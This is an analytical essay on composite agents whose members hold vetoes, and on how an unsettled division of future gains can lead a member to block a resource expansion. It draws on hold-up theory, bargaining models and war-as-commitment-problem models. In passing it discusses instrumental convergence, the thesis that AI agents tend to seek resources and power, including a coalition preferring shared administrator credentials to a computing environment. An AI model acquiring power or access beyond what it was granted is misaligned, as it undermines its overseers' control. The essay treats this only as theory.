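# Unsettled division of future gains as an obstacle to unanimous agreement on expansion

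## Agreeing to grow before agreeing how to share

A composite agent is an agent modeled as several members with different goals who make decisions jointly. The members might be the competing drives of one person, the traders in a market, or the conflicting tendencies that training leaves in a neural network. The strictest way to combine their views is a unanimity rule, which lets any member veto a decision. Under this rule, an expansion, meaning a joint decision to acquire resources the composite does not yet have, can fail even if it would increase the total available to everyone. If the members have not settled how to divide the larger total, one who expects to end up worse off may veto the expansion.

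### A committee with vetoes

The textbook rational agent has a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In 2019 John Wentworth described an agent that has no such function and yet does nothing foolish. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) repeats his example of an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom. This agent refuses to swap either pizza for the other, whereas an indifferent agent would accept both swaps. Nobody can drain its money through a cycle of small paid trades, because it never makes the first one.

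Wentworth explained this behaviour with a committee in which one member wants anchovies, the other wants mushrooms, and the pizza changes only if neither objects. From the outside, the committee seems stubbornly attached to whatever pizza it already has. He argued that a committee with vetoes and enough members can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as those preferences contain no cycles.

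Markets were his main real-world example. Traders accept only deals that leave them no worse off, so a market as a whole will take a good offer from outside. But traders will never agree on their own to move wealth from some of them to others. When every member holds a veto, a change that only redistributes wealth cannot pass, because some members would lose what others gain.

Vetoes can also block changes that everyone would welcome. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, two people share a pizza. The first values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while the second values them at 1, 2 and 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because the first vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy and the second vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell now think that members in this position would contract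 with each other in advance and end up behaving together like an ordinary utility maximiser, unless bargaining breaks down. With expansion, one might worry that it would.

### Why resources look like common ground

Acquiring resources looks like one of the least contentious things a committee could vote on. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom (2012) stated for artificial agents, sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar intermediate goals, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. Money is useful both to a member that wants to compose symphonies and to one that wants to plant forests, even though they may disagree about nearly everything the composite could finally do.

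The essay *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* extends this idea to groups. As a group takes in more agents with more varied goals, it can do more, but fewer subgoals are useful to all its members. The subgoals that remain will be very general, so a large and mixed group should end up collaborating on things that serve almost any purpose.

The argument assumes that the members' goals do not conflict. The essay adds in passing that a coalition might prefer resources its members can share without dividing them, such as administrator credentials to a shared computing environment, to resources it has to split, such as money. This point seems to deserve more weight. Instrumental convergence concerns resources that an agent will itself control, and no member yet controls money held by the composite. Even if every member wants more resources, it does not follow that every member wants the composite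 to have more. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about the wish to rule alone, which is also a convergent goal, but one where each agent wants to be the ruler itself.

The strength of the thesis is disputed even for a single agent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models ignorance of an agent's final goals by drawing its utility function at random, with no bias between outcomes, and treats a goal as convergent if most agents drawn this way would have reason to pursue it. He finds some truth in the claim that power, which includes resources, is such a goal. But one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals, so the claim has limited predictive use. This limitation is less severe for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney also reports the doubts of two other philosophers: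 Gallow does not count power-seeking among the genuinely convergent goals, and Thorstad finds that the existing formal arguments do not show what they are meant to.

For composite agents, it matters little who is right. If the thesis holds in full for every member, each will resist any expansion that leaves it holding less than before, however much the total grows.

### Two members and sixteen units

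Suppose a composite agent has two members, A and B, who each hold 5 units of resources and can each veto an expansion. The expansion would raise their total from 10 units to 16, net of all costs. They would then divide all 16 units, including the 5 that B started with.

If the later division goes 3 to 1 in A's favour, A ends with 12 units and B with 4. B would get 5 without the expansion, so it vetoes the expansion, although the total would have risen by 6.

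B's refusal also hurts A, who stays at 5. An even split after expansion would have given each member 8, and A could have taken 10 and still left B better off at 6. Many other divisions would also leave both better off than not expanding. A settlement is an agreement, made before the expansion, on the division or on a rule for it. If the members could reach a settlement that B could rely on, B would have no reason to object.

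B refuses the expansion because it foresees the division, not out of spite or a mistake about the size of the gain. The expansion itself takes nothing from B. The loss comes only with the division, so a short-sighted B would approve the expansion and end up with 4. The members of Wentworth and Lorell's pizza committee are short-sighted in this way, since they judge each trade by its immediate result. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and suggest valuing each position by what it is likely to lead to. B would then value the expansion at 4 and the status quo at 5.

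### Hold-up

B fears what economists call hold-up, which means using a contribution that a partner can't recover to demand better terms from that partner afterwards. For example, a builder tears out a householder's old kitchen and then raises the price. The householder pays because hiring someone else to finish the job would cost more.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a contract fixing the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and purity is hard to specify in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may well permit the mine to supply it. The mine can then demand a high price for switching to cleaner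 coal, because bringing coal in from elsewhere would be very expensive for the plant.

The agreement between plant and mine is an incomplete contract, meaning that it does not provide for some future situations. In Hart's view, actual contracts are generally incomplete, as lawyers have long known.

Economists call the time before the parties commit themselves *ex ante* and the time after *ex post*. The plant's owners could have built somewhere else ex ante, but ex post they have a plant beside this particular mine. Their disagreement point, which is what they get if a negotiation fails, is now much worse. So is their bargaining power, the general term for whatever determines how much a party obtains when a division is negotiated.

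The same shift can happen to B. Before the expansion, B can keep its 5 units by saying no. Afterwards, those units are part of the common stock and B can no longer block the expansion. If talks over the division then collapse, B may get far less than 5. B's status quo payoff, which is what it gets if there is no expansion, is therefore distinct from its disagreement point in the later talks, which is what it gets if the members expand and then fail to agree on a division.

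Hart's theory assumes that the plant's owners foresee all this, even though they cannot write a contract that prevents it. They may build at an equal distance from several mines, accepting higher transport costs to avoid depending on one supplier. In the formal models, the renegotiation ex post is efficient, but the prospect of it deters investment ex ante, and that lost investment is the waste. B's veto causes a similar but starker waste, because it stops the expansion altogether and allows no compromise like the site between mines.

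### Two literatures

Most of the economic theory on this problem dates from the 1970s and 1980s. Ronald Coase had asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could just sign contracts with one another. Oliver Williamson took up the question in 1975, as did Klein, Crawford and Alchian in 1978, both without much mathematics. Hart recalls that he and Sanford Grossman worked intensely on the problem for ten days in the summer of 1983, and made progress once they asked who has the right to decide what a contract leaves out. Their model appeared in 1986, and Hart extended it with John Moore in 1990.

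The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) summarized the result when Hart shared that year's Nobel prize in economics. Whoever holds the right to decide in unforeseen situations has more bargaining power, and so gets a better deal once there is output to divide. This strengthens that party's incentive to invest and weakens the other party's. The running example is similar, with A holding the right to decide and B as the other party.

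Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) presented the idea that a mind might be a society of smaller agents, but the work that models members with vetoes starts with Wentworth in 2019. Others have since written more directly about the internal politics of agents. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo describes goals inside a single agent as having bargaining positions and differing in their ability to make binding agreements, which no member can escape or rewrite alone. In his account, an unsophisticated member might keep significant influence while others become far more intelligent, because it locked that influence in early. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit considers systems where it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents, and complains that nobody has a good mathematical formalism for them.

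*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents each member of a group as a probability distribution over outcomes. Each member values an outcome by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. The group is represented by a blend of its members' distributions, and it counts as unanimous if each member expects to do at least as well under the blend as under its own distribution.

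If only two outcomes are possible and two members assign them different probabilities, no blend helps one member without hurting the other. The blended probability must fall between theirs, so it moves the wrong way for at least one of them. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain if the blend multiplies the members' weighted probabilities together. Simple averaging never achieves this, and for some groups of members, multiplying doesn't either, whatever positive weights are used.

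Still, the members in this theory gain or lose by joining the composite, not by acquiring something together and then dividing it. Hart and his colleagues were writing about firms and investors. The claim that hold-up can stop a composite agent from expanding is largely an inference from these two bodies of work, and it depends on the assumptions of both.

### Do minds have members?

The most questionable of those assumptions is that the members exist. "Member" is a modelling choice, and its fit to real minds is disputed.

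Wentworth conjectured, on evolutionary grounds, that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee in most situations. Rearranging a committee of consistent members gives another committee, which still will not waste resources by trading in circles. Randomly changing some other architecture probably will produce that kind of waste, so committees should be easier for natural selection to improve.

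Critics reply that the model fits a single human mind poorly, and that the idea is much more popular among computer scientists than among neuroscientists. The brain's specialised components need not be anything like agents. Incomplete preferences also don't prove that an agent has members, because they can result from a lack of information or limited computing power. In that case, a committee that reproduces the agent's choices is just a convenient description. Others question the unanimity rule, suspecting that many internal decisions follow something closer to majority rule. Defenders answer that only the members strong enough to block a given decision need to be counted.

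The critics seem right that reproducing an agent's choices does not establish what is inside it. The expansion case needs even more evidence, because B has to forecast the later division, compare 4 with 5, and block the decision because of that comparison, whereas a member of the pizza committee needs only a ranking of toppings. Partners in a firm can plainly do what B does. Whether a person's drives or the competing tendencies in a neural network can do it is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between the two.

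## Working out what each member expects and whether it will refuse

Suppose that the members of a composite agent can look ahead as well as partners in a firm can. To predict whether a member will veto an expansion, we need to compare what it expects to hold after the later division with its status quo payoff. The status quo payoff is usually easy to observe, but what the member expects is harder to work out because it depends on how the members will divide the gains, and three common division rules can give very different answers for the same two members.

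### A weighted sum

The standard way to merge several utility functions is to multiply each member's utility by a fixed weight and add the results. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under assumptions that seem reasonable, a group that itself behaves like an expected utility maximiser must do this. Such a group picks the division with the highest sum.

A member with a quarter of the weight will not necessarily get a quarter of the stock. In Ngo's example of Alice, Bob and some cakes, no choice of weights makes the merged agent aim for an even split, because Alice and Bob each value every further cake as much as the last. If one of them has the greater weight, the weighted sum of their utilities is highest when that person gets all the cakes, however small the difference in weight. With equal weights, every division gives the same sum, so the merged agent is indifferent, and the tiniest incentive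 could lead it to give everything to one of them.

Shares depend on the shapes of the utility functions as well as on the weights. In the running example, A and B hold 5 units each and could expand to a total of 16. Here, A has three times B's weight. If both value units linearly, as Alice and Bob value cakes, A gets all 16. If each values its holding at the square root of the number of units, so that each further unit adds less value, A gets 14.4 and B gets 1.6. If each values its holding at the logarithm of the number of units, A gets 12 and B gets 4, the only one of these three splits that is proportional to the weights.

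The shares can also change as the total grows. Suppose A values units linearly and B values them logarithmically, and they choose weights that divide their original 10 units evenly. When B holds 5 units, a small increase in B's share adds as much to the weighted sum of their values as the same increase in A's. Beyond that point it adds less, so every extra unit goes to A. Weights that looked fair when there were 10 units therefore divide 16 units into 11 for A and 5 for B.

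The sum also depends on how each member's utilities are scaled. Doubling every number in A's utility function leaves A's preferences unchanged but has the same effect on the sum as doubling A's weight. Ngo adds that members may have no way to learn one another's utilities except by asking, and that they could lie.

A commenter on Ngo's essay thought that the cake example failed to take linear preferences seriously. If Alice values every cake equally, an even chance of getting all the cakes is worth as much to her as getting half of them for certain. She and Bob could do slightly better by building an agent that gives every cake to whichever of them turns out to take fewer resources to supply. If each is equally likely to be that person, each expects half the cakes plus part of the resources saved.

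The commenter seems right about this. By the same arithmetic, a linear B would agree to expand in return for an even chance of all 16 units, which is worth 8 on average, and would accept any chance of 5 in 16 or better. But a B with square-root utility values that even chance only as much as 4 units for certain, so it would rather keep its 5. The loser of the draw would also have a strong incentive to go back on the deal. Ngo accepted the commenter's points but answered that the approach fails once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal.

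### A weighted product

Nash bargaining multiplies where the previous rule adds. It selects the division that gives the largest product of the members' gains over their disagreement points. The chapter *Bargaining Theory* gives a version for members with different bargaining powers, which raises A's gain to the power α and B's gain to the power 1 − α before multiplying. Here α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the stronger A is. The same rule underlies geometric rationality, an approach to decision theory that uses products and geometric averages in places where the standard theory uses sums and ordinary averages.

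Multiplying removes the problem of scale, because doubling all of A's utilities doubles every product and leaves the best division unchanged. It also gives the weaker member some protection. A division that gives either member no gain has a product of zero, so the rule never selects it if another division would benefit both. If Alice and Bob have equal bargaining power and would get nothing by disagreeing, splitting the cakes equally is a solution.

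When both members value units linearly, each receives what it would get if the talks failed, plus a share of the remainder proportional to its bargaining power. The outcome of failed talks, or disagreement point, can therefore determine whether a member gains or loses. Suppose A has three quarters of the bargaining power and B has the rest. If failed talks would return both members to their original 5 units, only 6 of the 16 units remain to divide, and A ends with 9.5 and B with 6.5. If failed talks would leave both with nothing, they divide all 16 units, and B ends with 4, which is less than it started with.

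The shape of the utility functions still matters. With equal bargaining powers and nothing to fall back on, B would get 8 units if both members had linear utility, but only about 5.3 if B had square-root utility and A had linear utility. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, states more generally that when talks might break down, the more risk-averse party has less bargaining power.

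### Renegotiating from power

If the members have settled nothing, they haven't agreed on weights or bargaining powers either, so these have to come from the situation the members will be in when they divide the resources.

According to Muthoo, patience is an important source of bargaining power. In his example, Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. If they are equally impatient, they will probably agree on £60,000. If Mohan desperately needs a house and Aruna is in no hurry, the price may reach £69,000. Bargaining power also depends on what each could get elsewhere and what each enjoys during the haggling, such as Aruna's continued use of the house. Within a composite agent, a member that had the use of the new resources during the talks would presumably have a similar advantage.

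Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, turn this kind of reasoning into a rule. They object that standard theory uses power to work out what would happen if talks failed, but then relies on an unrelated principle to divide the gains from agreeing. In their account, the strength each party would have in a conflict determines both the outcome if talks fail and the division of the gains.

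They illustrate this with two siblings who inherit 10 euros. A legal dispute would waste 7 euros and leave the stronger sibling with 2 and the weaker with 1, so any agreement must give them at least those amounts. Once the siblings accept this, only 7 euros remain to divide. A dispute over those 7 would waste 4 and again leave them with 2 and 1, so any agreement must give them at least 4 and 2 in total. Repeating the argument until nothing remains gives the siblings about 6.67 and 3.33 euros, the same two-to-one ratio as in the dispute. Nash bargaining with equal powers would give them 5.5 and 4.5, because it divides the 7 euros saved by avoiding the dispute equally.

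The choice between these rules can decide B's vote. If a fight over the 16 units would waste 8 of them and leave A with 6 and B with 2, Nash bargaining with equal powers gives A 10 units and B 6, so B gains from expanding. If fights over smaller amounts would also leave A with three times as much as B, the argument of Esteban and Sákovics gives A 12 and B 4, so B loses from expanding.

For simple cases like this one, they show that their solution is the same as a weighted product in which the bargaining powers are proportional to what each party would get from a conflict. The theory adds an explanation of where those powers come from. It assumes that the parties are rational and perfectly informed about each other. Under these assumptions, they always reach an agreement that wastes nothing.

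The members may waste something, but even if they don't, B can regret agreeing to expand, because in the later talks it can insist only on the 2 units it would get from a fight, not its original 5.

I expect a weighted sum to be a good forecast only for members that have irreversibly merged their goals into a single utility function. A weighted product fits members that will negotiate from a known fallback. For members that have settled nothing, the most realistic forecast seems to be that they will renegotiate based on the power each will have after the expansion, which may differ from what it has now.

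### The acceptance condition

B has no reason to veto the expansion if it expects at least its status quo payoff of 5 units. If the members divide all 16 units, B needs at least 5/16 of the total, or just over 31%. More generally, the smallest share a member will accept is its status quo payoff divided by the total after expansion. A has the same threshold, so both will accept any division that gives B between 5/16 and 11/16.

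The table applies this test to some of the forecasts above.

| How the members divide the 16 units | A gets | B gets | Does B veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 3 to 1 for A, linear utilities | 16 | 0 | Yes |
| Weighted sum, 3 to 1 for A, logarithmic utilities | 12 | 4 | Yes |
| Weighted product, 3 to 1 for A, each falls back on 5 | 9.5 | 6.5 | No |
| Equal powers in a product, A falls back on 6 and B on 2 | 10 | 6 | No |
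| Renegotiation, A would win any fight by 3 to 1 | 12 | 4 | Yes |

B owned half of the original resources, so it can accept a considerable drop in its share, and the larger the expansion, the further its share can fall. If the total rose to 20 units, a 3 to 1 division would leave B with the 5 units it started with, so it would have no reason to object. Two members that can't agree on a modest expansion might therefore agree on one that doubles their resources, even if they expect to divide the total in the same proportions either way.

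B may also be unsure how the units will be divided. Suppose it thinks the members will split the 16 units either evenly, giving it 8, or 3 to 1, giving it 4. If it values units linearly, it will accept as long as it thinks the even split has at least a one in four chance. So in this example, uncertainty alone isn't enough to make B veto, and it will refuse only if it is fairly confident of the 3 to 1 split.

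A poor share of the gain isn't enough to make a member refuse either. Suppose each member keeps its original 5 units, and they divide only the gain of 6. A 3 to 1 division gives B 1.5 of those units, so it ends with 6.5 and accepts. It may think the terms unfair, but refusing would leave it with less. Even if A took the whole gain, B would have no reason to object, since it would still have its 5 units. B refused the same 3 to 1 ratio when all 16 units were up for division. To predict its vote, we need to know whether it will get a quarter of the gain or a quarter of all 16 units, which include the 5 it already had.

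We also can't predict the vote from the total alone. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* describes a market in peppers and mushrooms whose two participants can turn down a pair of trades that would together leave the market with one more mushroom and no fewer peppers. Each participant cares about their own holdings rather than the market's total.

### When old holdings are at risk

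A poor share leads most directly to a veto when the expansion reopens the division of what the members already had. This happens when B's original 5 units go into the common stock and B gets back only 4 of the 16.

Reopening can also be partial. Suppose each member puts a fraction of its old holdings into the common stock, keeps the rest, and the members divide the stock 3 to 1. If they reopen 60%, each member keeps 2 units, and the stock contains the 6 units they contributed plus the gain of 6. B receives 3 of those 12 units, which brings its total back to 5. B gains from the expansion if less than 60% is reopened and vetoes it if more is. A smaller gain or a worse ratio for B would lower this limit.

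### When one member pays

Now suppose that old holdings are safe from redivision, but B alone pays for the expansion. The expansion brings in 10 units and costs B 4, so the net gain is still 6. By the time the members divide the 10 units, B has already spent its 4 and can't get them back. If they divide them 3 to 1 in A's favor, B receives 2.5. It ends with 5 − 4 + 2.5 = 3.5 units, while A ends with 12.5.

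B therefore vetoes the expansion. B would need 4 of the 10 units, or 40%, to break even. If the members had repaid B's costs before dividing the remainder, any share would have been enough.

This is hold-up: B's outlay produces 10 units, and A takes 7.5 of them.

So far B has had to choose between investing 4 units and investing nothing. When B can choose how much to invest, B invests too little, which is the classic result in the economics of hold-up. Let *g(i)* be the number of units that an investment of *i* units brings in, and suppose each further unit invested adds less than the one before. The members' combined holdings are largest when *g(i)* − *i* is largest. That happens when one more unit of investment would bring in exactly one more unit of resources, or *g′(i)* = 1.

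B pays the whole cost but receives only a share *s* of what comes in. It therefore chooses *i* to maximise *s* × *g(i)* − *i*, and stops when *g′(i)* = 1/*s*. If *s* is a quarter, B stops investing once another unit would bring in less than 4. It passes up investments that would bring in 2 or 3 units for each unit spent, because it would lose money on them. The same happens with any share smaller than 1, although less is lost when B's share is larger.

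Suppose *g(i)* is 5 times the square root of *i*, so that investing 4 units brings in 10, as before. The two members together would gain most by investing 6.25 units, for a joint net gain of 6.25. If B receives half of what comes in, it invests about 1.6 units and the joint net gain falls to 4.7. If it receives a quarter, it invests only 0.4 units and the joint net gain falls to 2.7. B still gains slightly in both cases, so it has no reason to veto these smaller expansions. It vetoes when the only expansion on offer requires it to invest 4 units and returns 2.5 to it.

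The scientific background to Hart's Nobel Prize derives the same result, too little investment, for an investor who needs a partner's machine to produce anything and splits the benefits equally with that partner. An investor who owned the machine would have a better fallback, producing something less valuable alone, but would still invest too little in the basic case. If investing improves the fallback quickly enough, the investor may even invest too much to get better terms.

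Hold-up may not always lead to too little investment. In the standard model, the parties invest first and bargain afterwards. In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, Che and Sákovics (2004) let them keep investing until they agree on terms, and found that sufficiently patient parties need not underinvest. Some inefficiency remains in certain cases, but they argue that sharing the surplus does not by itself cause it. Hold-up may therefore be less of a problem for a composite agent that can expand in small steps, with its members negotiating as they go, than for one considering a single large purchase.

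### Other reasons to refuse

B might also veto an expansion that would leave it with more units than before.

One reason is that A may use its gains against B's goal. Suppose B wants forests and A wants farmland. Each member keeps what it already has, and they divide a gain of 6 units 3 to 1, so A gets 4.5 and B gets 1.5. A will use some of its new resources to clear trees. If each unit A gains harms B's goal more than a third as much as each unit B gains helps it, B loses overall and vetoes. If the harm per unit equals the help, B needs at least half of the gain to avoid a loss.

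B might also refuse because it expects better terms later. In Muthoo's example, Aruna would make a profit of £2,000 by selling at £52,000, but she turns the offer down because the housing market might improve and let her make £3,000 by selling to someone else. Similarly, if delay doesn't reduce the value of a gain, B might refuse 1.5 units today because it sees a better than even chance of gaining 3 units from an even split later. B's status quo payoff should therefore include whatever it expects to obtain after refusing, which can be more than it holds now.

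B may be using this kind of veto only as a bargaining tactic, and the expansion may go ahead later on better terms for B. But Muthoo points out that negotiators sometimes commit themselves to incompatible demands, which can lead to damaging delay or no agreement at all.

Finally, B may care about its position relative to A. The members start out equal, but if they divide the gain 3 to 1, B gains 1.5 units and A ends up 3 units ahead. B then vetoes if it counts each unit of A's lead as a loss of more than half a unit. This could be simple envy, but B might also worry about A's lead even if it cares only about its own resources, because it expects further divisions in which A could use that lead to get better terms.

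### Gains without a division

These reasons all concern the division of resources or its consequences. Members can also gain simply by acting together. In the theory of Lee and colleagues, for example, the group blends its members' probability distributions, and each member scores an outcome by the logarithm of the probability that member assigns to it.

An example with three outcomes shows how everyone can gain when the blend multiplies probabilities. Two members each give 90% to the same outcome. The first gives 8% and 2% to the remaining two outcomes, and the second gives them 2% and 8%. Multiplying their probabilities with equal weights and rescaling gives about 92% to the shared favourite and 4% to each of the others. Each member's expected score rises from about −0.375 to −0.360, because the blend puts more weight on the outcome they both favour and less on the outcomes they disagree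 about.

Lee and colleagues explain that simple averaging fails because it amounts to letting a randomly chosen member act as dictator, which can badly hurt a member whose preferences strongly oppose the dictator's. Alice and Bob's lottery over the cakes is also a random dictatorship. It suits them only because each values cakes linearly and is content with an even chance of getting none.

Lee and colleagues also show that a member made up of smaller members can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. Suppose B ends up with 6.5 units but is made up of two parts with different goals. B as a whole meets the acceptance condition, yet one of its parts might expect to do worse than before. If that part can veto B's decisions, it must also meet the condition, based on a forecast of how B will divide the 6.5 units between its parts.

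## Why a promise to share later may not be believed

Both members would gain from an even split of the 16 units, so A has good reason to promise one. But the expansion may also make A stronger, and A could then reopen the deal and insist on 12. B may doubt the promise even if it believes A intends to share, because A's incentives may change once A is stronger.

Much of the work on this problem concerns states that bargain over land. Land is valuable in itself and also supports armies, so a state that gives some up will bargain from a weaker position later.

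### Two states and a border

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide a fixed territory anew in every period. State 1 proposes a division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. If state 2 accepts, both enjoy their land for that period, and the next round starts from the new border. If state 2 fights, the winner takes the whole territory permanently, the loser disappears, and both suffer losses from the war.

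State 1's chance of winning depends on the fraction of the territory it held in the previous period, so the current division determines its chance of winning in the next. Land it has only just demanded does not help it fight now, because it has had no time to exploit it.

Suppose state 1 held a fraction *y* last period and now demands *x*. Its chance of winning a war is *p(y)* now and will be *p(x)* next period. State 2 accepts if

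(1 − *p(y)*) / (1 − δ) − *c* ≤ *u*(1 − *x*) + δ × [(1 − *p(x)*) / (1 − δ) − *c*]

The left side is state 2's value from fighting now. State 2 wins with probability 1 − *p(y)* and then holds the whole territory, which is worth 1 in every period. The discount factor δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one, so a permanent income of 1 is worth 1/(1 − δ) today. State 2's cost of war is *c*.

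On the right-hand side, *u*(1 − *x*) is what state 2 gets from one period on the land it has left. The bracket is the value of fighting next period at the new odds, and δ discounts it. State 2 may never fight, but state 1 will raise its next demand until state 2 is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so continued peace is worth the same to state 2 as war. A larger demand hurts state 2 by taking more of its land now and worsening its odds in any later war.

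### Peace, one slice at a time

Fearon found that state 2 makes the first concession rather than fight if three conditions hold: the states can divide the land as finely as they like, neither likes taking risks, and *p* is continuous, so that a small change in territory changes the odds of winning only slightly. State 1 can then always find a demand that state 2 will accept, and it prefers making that demand to fighting. It takes the land a little at a time, a method known as salami tactics.

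In the simplest case, each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. State 1 then takes a slice of *c*(1 − δ)² in every period until state 2 has no land left. If *c*, state 2's loss from fighting a war, equals what the whole territory yields in one period, and δ is 0.9, each slice is 1% of the territory. If land had no effect on power, state 1 would take 10% at once and then stop. So state 2 resists harder when land brings power, but no single slice is large enough to justify a war.

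If the states start out even, state 2 values this slow decline at 4, the same as fighting at the outset and less than the 5 it would get from keeping half the land forever. Economists would still call the outcome efficient because nobody destroys anything.

Whether one state is eliminated depends largely on how sharply the odds of winning respond to territory when the two sides are nearly equal. With the same costs and discount factor, if an extra 1% of the land raises a state's chance of winning by only half a percentage point, concessions lead to a stable border from almost any starting point, with state 1 holding 70% of the land. This advantage comes from making all the demands, and it shrinks as the states become more patient. If an extra 1% of the land instead raises the chance of winning by 2 points, state 1 absorbs its neighbour when it starts with more than 40% of the land and shrinks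 to almost nothing when it starts with less.

Fearon showed that this contrast holds for any bargaining procedure in which both states can always choose to fight, as long as the border moves in only one direction and each state would rather fight than accept certain divisions forever. The simplest case does not meet the last condition, so the procedure matters there, and state 2 disappears only because state 1 makes every demand.

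### When power jumps

War becomes possible when *p* is not continuous. For example, two capitals may lie at opposite ends of a territory with a river halfway between them. A state that holds its entire bank is hard to attack, but one that loses any of it can expect rapid defeat. If state 1 is somewhat better at turning land into military strength, it may prefer war to the existing border at the river. A small concession would satisfy it but would also put its army across the river, and nothing would then stop it from demanding the rest. State 2 may therefore prefer to fight while it still holds its bank. Both would do better if state 1 could take a little land and commit to stopping there.

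Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that several apparently different causes of war share one mechanism, a shift in power too large and too fast for any believable promise to make up for it. One is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival overtakes it. Another is the fear of a first strike, since a state that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to hit first. A third is the bargaining over land that Fearon described.

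Powell's condition compares what each side can secure by force with everything there is to divide. Let *V* be the value of all present and future benefits. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what states 1 and 2 can each guarantee themselves by fighting, and suppose that state 1 is about to grow stronger. Conflict is certain if

δ*M*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *V* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)]

The left side measures the shift in power towards state 1. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each state receives what it could secure by fighting. To keep the peace, state 1 must offer state 2 at least *M*₂(now). It can give up all of today's benefits, but it can't credibly promise to accept less than *M*₁ from the next period on, because it could then get that much by force. If the most it can credibly offer is less than *M*₂(now), state 2 fights.

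For very patient states and a war that destroys a fifth of everything, state 1's chance of winning must rise by more than 25 percentage points to make a preventive war certain. In Fearon's model, by contrast, a jump of any size can be enough if the states are patient. Powell traced part of this difference to who makes the offers. The side making them keeps whatever peace saves, which helps offset a loss of power. The same 25-point threshold applies when the declining side makes the offers, but any jump can be enough when it only receives them, because it then keeps none of the savings.

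### A growing total and a free refusal

In Fearon's model, the states divide a fixed territory, and state 2 can refuse a demand only by starting a war. In the composite agent, the total grows, and B can refuse by voting no and keeping its 5 units.

Growth makes agreement easier, since B's holdings can rise even as its share falls. But agreement is also harder because B loses nothing by refusing. State 2 makes one small concession after another because war would be worse, whereas B has no reason to accept even a small loss. The same fear that leads to gradual concessions between states can therefore lead to a veto inside a composite agent.

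This assumes that A respects the veto. If A could punish B for voting no, B would be back in state 2's position. If a fight would leave B with 3 units, for example, B would vote for an expansion that leaves it with 4, and the composite would grow at B's expense.

Powell's reasoning applies here if the members draw value from their units in each period, as the states do from their land. B can secure 5 units a period by refusing. If the expansion goes ahead, A can insist on 12 of the 16 units in every period after the first. The most A can credibly offer is therefore all 16 units in the first period and 4 in each later one. This is enough for B only if the discount factor δ is at most 11/12. A more patient B will refuse whatever A offers for the first period, because the 5 units a period that B can secure now and the 12 that A can secure later add up to 17, more than the 16 available.

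Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, a later handbook chapter, comes even closer to B's choice. There a faction in power decides whether to make an investment that would enlarge the next period's total. Whoever holds power then will take everything. The faction's chance of still being in power is *p* if it does not invest and *p′* if it does. The investment increases the total by a fraction *r* and costs a fraction *k* of today's total. The faction invests if

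*k* ≤ *pr* + (*p′* − *p*)(1 + *r*)

The first term on the right is the faction's old share of the growth. The second is the change in its share, applied to the whole enlarged total. If we read the chances as shares, then for B *p* = 1/2, *p′* = 1/4 and *r* = 0.6. B gains 3 units from its old share of the growth but loses 4 because its share of the whole falls. It therefore refuses, even though the expansion costs it nothing. In ordinary hold-up, shares stay the same, so a faction would always accept a free expansion.

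For A, both terms are positive, and they add up to 7 units. A would therefore give up as much as 7 units for an expansion that adds only 6. Powell points out that factions may favour wasteful projects because the projects strengthen their hold on power. B's veto can thus block expansions that are bad for the composite as well as good ones.

*The Tyranny of Inequality* (Rajan and Zingales, 1995) describes closely connected parties who turn down opportunities that would benefit both, even when they could write a good contract for the opportunity itself. Other parts of their relationship lie outside any contract, so they cannot separate the size of the gain from its effect on who gets what. This is probably the closest parallel in economics to B's veto.

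It is less clear how often power shifts far enough to matter. Powell concedes that his condition seems to require very large shifts, and that the best statistical evidence for the mechanism comes from American state politics. Democrats who expected to lose control soon were more likely to impose procedural rules on state agencies that make policies harder to reverse. In a legislature, a few seats can decide who controls everything. A composite agent that expands by unanimity but divides gains by majority vote would be similarly sensitive to a few votes. Power may shift more gradually in one that divides gains by bargaining.

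### Trading power as well as resources

If A's future strength is the problem, A could offer to give some of it up. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) adds this option to a two-period model in which a rapid shift in power would otherwise cause war. When the states can trade military capabilities as well as territory, war never occurs in the model, however large the expected shift. The paper's examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States limited a fleet that was on course to overtake Britain's. The treaty involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

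In the composite agent, how much B has to fear therefore depends on where A's extra strength comes from. If strength comes only from holding units, an even split of the 16 would leave the members as evenly matched as they were at 5 each. B has more to fear if the expansion favours A in another way, for instance because A is better at using the new resources or gets control of them first.

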